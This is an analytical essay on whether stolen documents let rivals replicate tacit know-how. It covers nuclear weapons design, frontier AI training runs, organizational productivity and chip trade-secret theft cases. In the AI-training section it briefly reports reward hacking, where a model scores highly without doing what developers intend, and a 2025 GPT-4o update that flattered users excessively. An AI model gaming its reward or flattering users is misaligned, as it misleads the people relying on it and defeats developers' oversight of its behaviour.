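The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons even if it kept all the documents. In their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they suggested that if nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, the necessary judgment might die with the people who had it, and their successors would have to reinvent much of the work.

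Part of their evidence comes from the first atomic bomb. Physicists understood the basic idea by early 1943, and Robert Oppenheimer had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems were practical, such as casting explosives without bubbles or cracks and making crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

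MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. By then, designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. They relied on experience to decide which parts of a simulation to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on the craft but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

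Britain's attempt to copy the American bomb shows how much practical knowledge even experienced people can lack. More than 20 members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them helped compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none of them knew how to make the plutonium crucibles, and nobody found a way to stop the explosive lenses from shrinking unevenly in their molds. The work took five years, longer than the original project, and the British changed the design. The Soviet Union, which had stolen a detailed description, also took slightly longer than the Americans.

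### Objections to the nuclear argument

An American experiment appears to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two young physicists, later joined by a third, to design a bomb using only published information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, they had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one about a year later. The project's editor, James Frank, told them their bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

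Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, doubts that the experiment's physicists succeeded. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, but in the surviving passages the laboratory reported that its own calculations disagreed with the physicists' on two figures, and that the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Nobody built the device, so the experiment did not test the skills that had taken up much of the work at Los Alamos.

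The laboratory also took great care to keep hints from the physicists. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. Such a hint would be relational knowledge that takes very little effort to pass on. A thief with a talkative contact at an AI company could likewise save a lot of work by asking which of several approaches is worth trying.

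The record of nuclear tests is a more serious problem for the argument. Every foreign program's first test seems to have worked, and the Soviet, French and Chinese programs had little or no direct contact with experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this as evidence against a strong version of their view. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953 even though its designers had access to Los Alamos's documents, but they were trying a different kind of bomb. A newcomer with a proven design may be more likely to succeed than a well-informed group attempting something new.

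The length of the foreign nuclear weapons programs doesn't show how long it took to learn to design a bomb, because each program also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took enormous effort. Many of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress judgment that only testing could develop. But supporters of a ban and computer specialists at the laboratories did not deny the need for judgment.

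Skill can also pass into equipment. Dennis describes how laboratories once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA reliably with the polymerase chain reaction, but now buy a machine. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every country can similarly now build basic gas centrifuges for enriching uranium without foreign help. But he told MIT News for *3 Questions* that knowing how to run a research and development program is one part that remains hard. His study concerns the production of bomb material, not bomb design.

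Iraq's engineers bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies, but by 1991 they had not settled on a practical bomb design, and a lack of skilled staff had held back the whole program. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge slows a program but does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi might accept that for simple weapons, since they concede in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

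AI developers should be able to rebuild lost skill faster than bomb designers could, because they can run thousands of small experiments, record nearly everything that happens inside the model, and copy a program exactly. A nuclear explosion destroys the instruments, and no two machined parts are quite alike. The largest AI training runs are an exception because they cost too much to repeat for practice.

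### Unwritten skill in a training run

**Choosing the data.** Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on a mixture of roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. It trained small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would suit a large model. Anyone can copy the percentages, but they describe Meta's collection of text, sorted by Meta's programs. A developer with better code or worse web pages might need a different mixture. Competent teams also disagree about basic choices. In 2025 Moonshot used a model to rewrite some of the training text for Kimi K2, a practice that Microsoft AI avoided.

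**Predicting a large run from small ones.** Meta ran its tests for Llama 3 at 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and planned a final run of 3.8 × 10²⁵, 3,800 times larger than the largest test. It fitted a curve to the test results, calculated an optimal size of 402 billion parameters for the final run, and built a model with 405 billion. Fitting such a curve is routine, but engineers need more judgment to decide whether the small tests resemble the large run closely enough for the curve to hold.

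Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, published an unusually frank account of a problem in training its small model SmolLM3. In 2025, after training the model on about a trillion tokens, its engineers noticed that it was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. They eventually traced the problem to how they had split the model across chips, because chips that held different parts of the network had started from the same random numbers. The predecessor had not needed splitting, so training it could not have exposed the fault. The engineers corrected the error and started again. A newcomer with the same code, but no earlier model to compare with, might have accepted the poor scores as normal.

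**Dealing with loss spikes.** During training, the loss should fall gradually, but sometimes it shoots up and the model may not recover. Meta's engineers met this problem repeatedly when they trained OPT-175B on 992 chips over about two months, and they published their logbook in 2022. Their usual remedy was to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. Someone still had to judge which copy to return to and how far to lower the rate. With experience, the engineers learned to look for a copy in which two internal measurements were still healthy. They also tried changing the optimizer mid-run, found that progress stalled, and changed it back.

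By 2025, developers had turned some of this skill into code. In a medium-sized test, Moonshot found that the Muon optimizer could make certain values inside the network grow out of control. Moonshot added a rule that scales down the relevant weights whenever those values pass a threshold, and trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. A rival can apply the published rule without the expertise it took to find the cause.

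In the roughly two years between OPT-175B and Llama 3, Meta moved much of its engineers' skill at handling hardware faults into software that a thief could copy. Training OPT-175B required at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures, and Meta replaced more than 100 machines during the run. Llama 3 ran on about 16 times as many chips, and in one 54-day period it had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three incidents required significant manual work because software handled the rest, and the system spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. However, that software was written for Meta's machines, and faults that slow a chip down without stopping it can still be hard to find.

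Designing rewards for reinforcement learning takes skill because a model may find a way to score highly without doing what its developers want. To avoid this, DeepSeek graded the first version of its R1 reasoning model with simple rules, such as checking whether a mathematical answer was correct, rather than with a second neural network. Such rules are easy to copy, but they don't work for qualities such as tact or good writing.

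OpenAI had trouble with those qualities in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard tests and a trial with users, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days. The testers' judgment, which caught something the measurements missed, is close to what Collins means by collective knowledge, since it depends on shared standards of how an assistant should behave.

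A written technique often leaves out what failed, because developers publish their successes far more often than their failures. DeepSeek's paper on R1 is an exception. It describes two approaches that did not work well: grading each step of the model's reasoning, and a search method similar to AlphaGo's.

A record of failed experiments is worth having even for a small model, since Hugging Face's experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 used more than half as much chip time as the final run. But the record can mislead, because an idea may have failed due to a programming error, or because the test was too small for a technique that helps only at larger scale. The people who ran the experiments may remember which failures they trusted.

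### What a thief finds in the repository

These examples come mostly from published papers and reports, which leave out far more than a company's internal files do. A thief who copies the experiment records and the whole repository, including past versions of the code and settings, gets much of what a reader of the paper would have to guess.

| Step | In a typical paper | In internal code and records | Mostly in people's heads |
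|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | Rough percentages | Filters, exact proportions, test results | What a different collection of text would need |
| Scaling predictions | A fitted curve | The individual small runs | Which results not to trust |
| Spikes and faults | A summary of incidents | Monitoring programs, repair notes | How to approach an unfamiliar fault |
| Rewards | The general method | Practice tasks, graders, known exploits | Whether the model's behavior is good enough |
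| Failed ideas | A few examples, if any | Logs of unsuccessful runs | Which failures were caused by mistakes |

A thief who steals working code gets all 20 of the choices that the engineer in the earlier example had to guess, and can run the code without understanding them. Bomb designers had no equivalent, because someone with a blueprint still has to make every part. Past versions of the code also show which changes engineers made and then reversed, and the company's internal messages may explain why. Most relational knowledge probably leaves a similar trace somewhere.

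Stolen code and records are less useful when the thief has to change something. Code written for one company's cluster may depend on that company's chips, network and private software, and a thief who replaces any of these has to redo choices the original engineers had already settled. The records may also be too large to understand quickly, although AI agents can help search them. Knowing which settings worked for one model is also not enough to design the next.

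A hired engineer can fill many of these gaps. Early theoretical work on implosion at Los Alamos was too formal until the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who had long experience with fluids and shock waves, supplied much of the physical intuition. Tuve needed only one Berkeley graduate to be confident of his cyclotron. But a frontier model involves more specialties than a cyclotron did, and an expert on rewards may know little about data or chip failures. Britain had the same difficulty with the bomb, because its scientists had not between them worked on every part of it.

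But the British also had to leave their written records at Los Alamos, and they spent years repeating experiments whose results were in those records. The Soviet designers had documents but nobody from Los Alamos to explain them. A company that stole a rival's repository and hired several of the engineers who wrote it would have both the documents and people who could explain them.

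## Organizational skill as a source of lasting gaps between firms

A rival that had an AI laboratory's records and several of its engineers might still perform worse, because part of a firm's skill lies in how its people work together. Economists have studied such skill for decades in ordinary industries, where inputs and output are much easier for outsiders to measure than at an AI developer. They find that some firms stay much more productive than their competitors for years, even when the better methods are not secret.

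### How large the gaps are and how long they last

Economists often write a plant's output as

Y = A × F(K, L, M),

where K is capital, L is labor and M is materials. F is the output to expect from those inputs, and A is total factor productivity, which captures everything else. If two plants use the same inputs and one produces twice as much, its A is twice as high.

In *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson (2010) compared plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made about 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile (a difference of 0.651 in the logarithm of total factor productivity). In China and India, the average ratio between these percentiles is more than 5.

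These gaps close slowly. According to the research that Syverson surveys, a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its advantage from one year to the next, measured in logarithms. An advantage of 1.92 would then shrink as follows:

| Years later | If 60% remains each year | If 80% remains each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92x | 1.92x |
| 1 | 1.48x | 1.68x |
| 3 | 1.15x | 1.40x |
| 5 | 1.05x | 1.24x |

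Even a twofold advantage is valuable in frontier AI. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the pace used earlier, a developer that gets 1.92 times as much from its inputs as an equally well-equipped rival is about three months ahead. That lead lasts as long as the ratio does, even as both developers improve.

A lasting gap between firms may have causes other than organizational skill. The productivity term A is whatever the measured inputs fail to explain, and Syverson calls it a measure of economists' ignorance. It can include secret processes, better machines than the accounts show, and luck. Because economists usually measure output by revenue, it can also include high prices in a market with little competition. The company effects in the regression on AI models also fail to separate organizational skill from other causes.

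Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues surveyed 32,000 American factories for *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017) and found that differences in management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development did. About 40 percent of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm, so a well-run company can still have badly run plants.

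### An experiment in Indian weaving mills

Well-managed plants may differ from others in many ways, so a survey cannot show that management causes the difference in performance. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that could show this. Starting in 2008, researchers randomly assigned 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants between them, to a treatment group or a control group. Consultants examined each plant for a month and recommended changes, then spent another four months helping the treatment plants carry them out.

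The recommendations covered 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines on a schedule, tracking inventory and holding daily meetings about quality. Among the treatment plants, 93 percent already recorded defects in their cloth, but none had a standard system for analyzing the records and acting on them.

The share of the 38 practices in use rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 in the control plants, which in effect had the written advice without the people who could help them use it. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 16.6 percent, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that each plant earned about $325,000 more profit a year. On a logarithmic scale, the productivity gain is about a tenth of a fivefold gap, so these practices would explain only a small part of the differences among Indian factories.

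The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. But many directors doubted the recommendations when they heard them, so the consultants had to start with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and move on to harder ones after the directors had seen results. Those doubts count against the view that a rival needs only to learn the secret, which the finding about information may seem to favor.

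When the team returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped some of the practices, and their average score had fallen from 60 percent to 46 percent. The control plants' average had fallen from 40 percent to 32 percent. Bloom and colleagues estimate that labor productivity was then 35 percent higher in the treatment group, but they had to infer this from the number of looms per worker.

The practices had spread within the treated firms, whose other plants had caught up with the ones that received help, but had hardly spread to the control firms, which were in the same industry and area. Treatment plants most often dropped a practice because a new plant manager had arrived. So an organization's skill can depend heavily on one person, and a rival that hires that person may gain some of the skill and weaken the firm they left. With only 17 firms, some of these patterns could be due to chance.

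### Agreements that no contract can specify

Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, argue that managers may know their firm is behind, know what the best firms do and spend heavily to catch up, yet be unable to get their organization to do the same. Lack of information cannot explain why such a firm falls behind. In their account, many valuable practices rest on relational contracts, informal agreements that people keep because they expect to go on working together. A formal contract cannot replace them, since nobody can define in advance what a fair bonus is or which problems are worth stopping work for.

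The theory shows when people will keep such an agreement. Suppose that someone receives a benefit C in every period of cooperation. By breaking the agreement, the person receives a larger benefit D once, and then a smaller benefit P in every later period because others no longer cooperate. Keeping the agreement pays if

r < (C − P) / (D − C),

where r is the rate at which the person discounts the future. It is higher when the relationship is likely to end soon.

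For example, suppose a researcher gains 3 units of benefit a year by sharing results openly. Hoarding them to win credit would bring 5 in the first year but only 2 in each later year, once colleagues had noticed. Sharing is the better choice if the annual discount rate, r, is below (3 − 2) / (5 − 3), or 0.5. If the only reason to discount the future is a chance s of leaving the company each year, then r = s / (1 − s), and hoarding becomes the better choice when s rises above one-third. The same people with the same instructions might therefore cooperate in a stable laboratory but not in one that keeps losing staff to competitors.

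Gibbons and Henderson describe the problem of credibility, whether people believe a promise, and add the problem of clarity, whether both sides understand what it means. Their example from research is the drug company Merck. From the 1980s, drug companies began to look for drugs by studying the mechanisms of disease instead of by large-scale trial and error. This required absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, and a company's scientists could keep up with academic research only by doing some themselves.

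Merck asked its scientists to behave almost like academics, but also to produce knowledge that would lead to drugs. Managers had no formula for judging whether a scientist was attending a conference for research or for pleasure. A scientist whose budget did not grow after several good papers could not easily tell whether the manager had broken a promise or reasonably concluded that no drug was in sight. Merck and its staff worked out what the arrangement meant over many years. Firms that managed this introduced more significant drugs than their competitors and grew faster, but the practice spread slowly even though the industry widely agreed that it worked.

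### General Motors and NUMMI

In 1984 General Motors and Toyota opened a joint car plant, NUMMI, in Fremont, California. General Motors wanted to learn how Toyota worked. In 1986 General Motors' plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, took 31 hours to assemble a car and had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, while Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan took 16 hours and had 45 defects per 100 cars. The hours are adjusted for differences between models.

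The Fremont site had been one of General Motors' least productive factories before the company closed it in 1982, with more than 1,000 worker grievances outstanding. Almost all of NUMMI's first assembly workers had worked there, yet NUMMI reached productivity and quality comparable to Toyota's Japanese plants. General Motors could see Toyota's methods working in an American factory that it partly owned.

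General Motors took more than 20 years to imitate Toyota's practices consistently, even though it had plenty of money and written instructions. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda at the time. Gibbons and Henderson count more than 300 books about Toyota.

Jeffrey Liker, a consultant to the company, recalled that a vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. Photographs would have shown the andon cord, a rope that workers on a Toyota assembly line pull when they see a problem. A supervisor comes to help, and if they cannot solve it quickly, the line may stop. For a popular model, a stopped line could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit.

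A photograph of the cord that stopped the line could not show why people used it properly. Workers had to believe that nobody would punish them for an honest mistake, and supervisors had to believe that workers would not pull it to get a rest. Both had to learn which problems justified a stop. Some General Motors plants installed the cord, but supervisors there yelled at workers who pulled it. Managers at a parts factory in New Jersey invited suggestions and received a great many, but they had assigned nobody to respond, and the workers soon lost interest.

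Earning trust cost Toyota money. In 1987 and 1988, when NUMMI was running at less than 65 percent of capacity, Toyota kept its promise not to lay off shop-floor workers and sent them to training classes. Union officials then began to suggest ways of cutting costs.

General Motors is an extreme case. Its executives had little experience of strong competition and spent much of the 1970s explaining away the Japanese companies' success, so part of the delay came from unwillingness to see the problem. The company also had to overcome decades of hostility between managers and workers. NUMMI shows that organizational skill can move fairly quickly when people who have it are in charge. Toyota needed only a few years to establish its system in Fremont, whereas General Motors had to spread it through a huge existing company using managers who had mostly never worked that way.

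### How far the comparison applies to AI laboratories

Some work in an AI laboratory seems to depend on the same kind of trust. An engineer who suspects a fault in a large training run must decide whether to ask for a halt, as Hugging Face's engineers did with SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens. A false alarm wastes expensive computing time, and colleagues will remember how managers treated the last person who raised one. Stealing the laboratory's files would not give a rival a staff willing to ask for a halt, even though the files would include a record of each previous one.

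This argument is an analogy, since nobody appears to have measured relational contracts at frontier developers or shown how much they contribute to a lead. There are also reasons to expect AI laboratories to copy each other faster than car companies did. They are much smaller than General Motors and have had less time to develop hostile habits. They can test many changes within days by comparing training losses, while a car company may wait years to see the effect of a new way of working. Their staff also often move between competitors and bring expectations about good work with them.

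Frequent staff moves also weaken informal agreements. A laboratory that hires many outsiders at once may gain their knowledge of techniques, but cooperation may be harder for a time.

### Meta's attempt to catch up

Meta's experience comes closest to a test. After its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, the company created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at very high pay. It put Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in charge. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for 2026.

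If a lead rests on a few ideas that people can carry in their heads, these hires should have quickly brought Meta close to the frontier. Meta should have stayed well behind, despite its money, if a lead rests mainly on long experience of working together.

Muse Spark, the first result of Meta's effort, came out in April 2026 after nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the release a bellwether for the whole effort. The model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, and placed fourth behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). According to *Life After Llama*, it was weak at coding and at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself with software tools.

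Meta then released a new version of Muse Spark every month or two. In July it claimed that Muse Spark 1.1 surpassed earlier products from its three main rivals (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026). Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 51, nine points below Anthropic's best model (*Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). Version 1.2 followed in August, and Artificial Analysis ranked Meta as tied with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for third place among American laboratories (*Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026).

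The headline of Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (September 2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier. The model's strongest setting, which Meta had so far offered only to partners, scored 62, and only Anthropic models scored higher. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, also scored 62, so by this measure Meta was about three months behind. Meta had also made up much of its deficit in agentic work. Version 1.3 scored 52 percent on a test of banking tasks, the best result of any model, up from 35 percent for version 1.2 a month earlier.

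Muse Wonder followed in October. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page gives it 44, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65. These scores are not directly comparable with September's because Artificial Analysis has since made its index much harder. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September, but the same setting has only 37 on the current index, according to the *Muse Spark 1.3* page. Scores in the next table are therefore comparable within a row but generally not between rows.

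| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Rival's model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | GPT-5.4 | 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 21 |

Even on the harder index, a gap of 21 points is large, three times the improvement from Muse Spark 1.3 to Muse Wonder. One possible reason is that Meta learned to do well on familiar kinds of test before it learned to build a model that copes with new and harder ones. Another is that Anthropic improved faster than Meta in the autumn. The comparison may also understate what Meta can do, because Artificial Analysis has not scored Muse Wonder Full, the larger model Meta announced at the same time.

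### Other explanations for Meta's results

The gap could reflect a choice about price. *Meta Sparks A Price War* says Meta is positioning itself as a low-cost competitor. In September, the generally available setting of Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per test task, compared with $0.95 for an OpenAI model with the same score. This explanation fits Muse Wonder less well, because that model costs almost three times as much per task as the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3.

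Meta may also have had less compute for research than its spending suggests. Capital spending pays for data centers that may open a year or more later, and Meta needs many of its chips for its social networks and advertising. Its late start also matters. Meta's larger models were much less efficient than DeepSeek's in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, and the new division rebuilt its training system from scratch. The unsigned website LabIndex reports that Muse Spark matched a Llama 4 model with a tenth of the compute. That tenfold gain in a year equals Anson Ho's best guess for the whole field, so it may have done little more than keep Meta from falling further behind.

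It is also unclear how much secret knowledge the hired researchers brought to Meta. They had confidentiality agreements with their former employers, and many may have honored them. In that case Meta acquired general skill without the secrets, and its results are weak evidence of how much stolen secrets would help. Any techniques the researchers did pass on dated from mid-2025, and some would have been obsolete by the time Meta trained Muse Wonder.

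Meta's progress does not fit the simple form of either view. Meta went from a failed release to within about three months of the leader in little more than a year by hiring experienced people and buying large amounts of compute. General Motors progressed far more slowly, even though it had better access to its rival. But Meta's advantages have not put it in the lead, and the most recent scores suggest its rivals still know how to do something it does not.

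### Fast entrants and changes of rank

xAI presents a harder problem for anyone who thinks that leads depend on long-established organizations. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and about two years later its Grok 3 roughly matched the leading models. In September 2026 its successor Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with no history of its own had become competitive in less time than a new designer of nuclear weapons needed to become useful.

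xAI acquired some of its skill by recruiting its first researchers from established laboratories. As a new company, it also had no old habits to replace, an advantage that Toyota's managers in Fremont and Meta's new division shared only in part. xAI also had many chips, which may have made up for Grok 3's poor efficiency, and a rival without so much hardware could not have taken the same route.

The ranking of the leading laboratories also changes faster than one would expect if organizational skill determined it. In early June 2026, only two laboratories had a model above 50 on the index, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six by mid-July. The top three models came from different companies and were within three points of each other, with Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, in third place. On October 28, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported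 that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on a newer version of the index.

Changes in the rankings are weaker evidence against lasting differences in skill than they appear. When the leaders are only a few points apart, whichever company released a model most recently is likely to be on top, even if the companies' abilities have not changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed close to the frontier through many changes of order. A twofold difference in productivity, worth about three months, could easily disappear from the rankings whenever the more productive company was between releases.

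Moonshot's result is harder to explain away. It had fewer chips than xAI and a smaller hiring budget than Meta, yet it finished ahead of both in July. Its organization may have been unusually skilled, or it may have used its competitors' techniques and model outputs.

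## What thieves made of stolen chip and weapons technology

Nobody outside Moonshot can check how much it took from its competitors. The records are better for chipmaking and weapons. Courts and historians have sometimes established what stolen technology a recipient obtained, and the recipient's later products show what it was able to do with that technology.

A chip factory puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps, together called a process. Companies name each generation of process in nanometers, and a smaller number means more circuits in the same area. A factory that follows the right steps can still produce mostly defective chips, so engineers may spend months or years raising the yield, the share of chips that work.

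### TSMC's suits against SMIC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) entered the same business in Shanghai in 2000. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring process documents. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million. TSMC sued again in 2006, and in 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused its trade secrets. SMIC then agreed to pay TSMC another $200 million and give it shares and warrants worth about a tenth of SMIC.

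SMIC had money, new equipment and many experienced staff, and it was producing chips within about two years of its founding, but it did not catch up with TSMC. It began volume production of 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC had started on a comparable generation. By then it had also recruited Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC head of research who had later worked for Samsung. In 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a phone, five years after TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometers.

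SMIC had become the world's third-largest contract chipmaker by 2024, so the early help may have been very valuable commercially. But TSMC kept developing new processes, and SMIC couldn't learn those from whatever it had taken by 2009. Export controls later held SMIC back too, by denying it the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. Its lag therefore reflects a lack of equipment as well as skill.

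### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of computers and phones. By 2016 Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron dominated the business, and two new Chinese companies set out to join them.

Fujian Jinhua had a local government's money but no technology for making DRAM memory chips. It hired United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop some. UMC had no DRAM technology either, because it had made only logic chips, which process data.

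UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, it hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, two of whom brought confidential files. After UMC's IT department found Micron material on one employee's computer, a senior vice president approved two laptops kept off the company network so that staff could keep reading the files unnoticed. One engineer used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set limits such as how close together a chip's features may be. UMC paid a $60 million fine.

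Other courts were more lenient. In January 2022 a Taiwanese appeal court cut one engineer's prison sentence from five and a half years to one, reduced UMC's fine for trade secret theft from 100 million Taiwan dollars to 20 million, and acquitted another defendant (TIPLO's *Taiwan's UMC faces TWD100 million fine in trade secret theft case* and *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron*, 2022). In February 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data. Jinhua and Micron had already dropped their claims against each other, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*.

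Jinhua's factory had failed long before the verdict. In a little over two years, the company had built a $6 billion plant, assembled a staff of about 1,000 and started a pilot line that made 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of a deadline for full production of 60,000 a month when the United States barred exports to it in October 2018. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that staff from the American equipment maker Applied Materials packed up and left on the day of the announcement. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, abandoned work on a second production line within days.

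UMC also withdrew. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua went home, and Jinhua expected to stop production by March 2019 as it ran out of imported materials, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. Nikkei Asia later reported that Huawei engineers had arrived to convert the plant to logic chips (Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*).

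After the ban, Jinhua still had whatever it had received from UMC. But it lost the machines, the materials and many of the people who knew how to use them at almost the same time, so the case cannot show which loss mattered most.

### Samsung's process at CXMT

The other new company, in Hefei, became ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both companies to be forced out. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

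CXMT began with technology it had obtained legally. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, trace its first designs to Qimonda, a German memory company that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders said they had acquired about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and in 2019 CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors. Wang and colleagues think he supplied knowledge the documents lacked, such as which design choices to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory into mass production.

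Qimonda's technology was by then several generations old. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, well over $1 billion, on the first 18-nanometer DRAM process, which it completed in 2016. The most useful document was the process recipe plan, which lists every manufacturing step with its equipment and settings.

A former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who went to work for CXMT, has described in court how the company got this recipe (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). CXMT's own first attempt at an 18-nanometer recipe was poor. Investigators found that an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on the process at Samsung, had copied information about it by hand onto 12 notebook sheets in September 2016. After Park joined CXMT, the company quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

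Jeon, whose job was to plan equipment purchases, inferred the recipe's origin partly from an order CXMT placed in 2018. The company bought 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, enough for the factory's full target output. A company without a proven process would normally buy in stages, in case some of the machines were wrong. Jeon testified that nobody would place such an order without a recipe that was certain to work.

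In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison for knowingly using leaked Samsung technology. He denied the charges throughout the trial and confessed only on appeal, when he had an obvious interest in seeming cooperative. Another former manager, surnamed Kim, received six years and four months in a retrial, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. Park is in China and wanted by Interpol.

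Most of the other defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen. They argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their own experience and memories. But prosecutors found a 98.2 percent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Prosecutors also allege that CXMT obtained SK hynix technology through a subcontractor in 2020.

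Even with Samsung's recipe, CXMT did not mass-produce 18-nanometer DRAM until 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes. Samsung had needed five years to invent the process, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026). The comparison is harsh on CXMT, because Samsung already had factories and decades of experience, while Jeon testified that CXMT started without even basic laboratories. Still, it suggests that finding the 615 steps was only part of what mass production required.

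CXMT also needed owners who could bear years of losses. Hefei's state investors supplied about 80 percent of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. In 2023 CXMT's chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for, and the company did not earn an annual profit until 2025. At the end of that year its accumulated losses were about 36.65 billion yuan.

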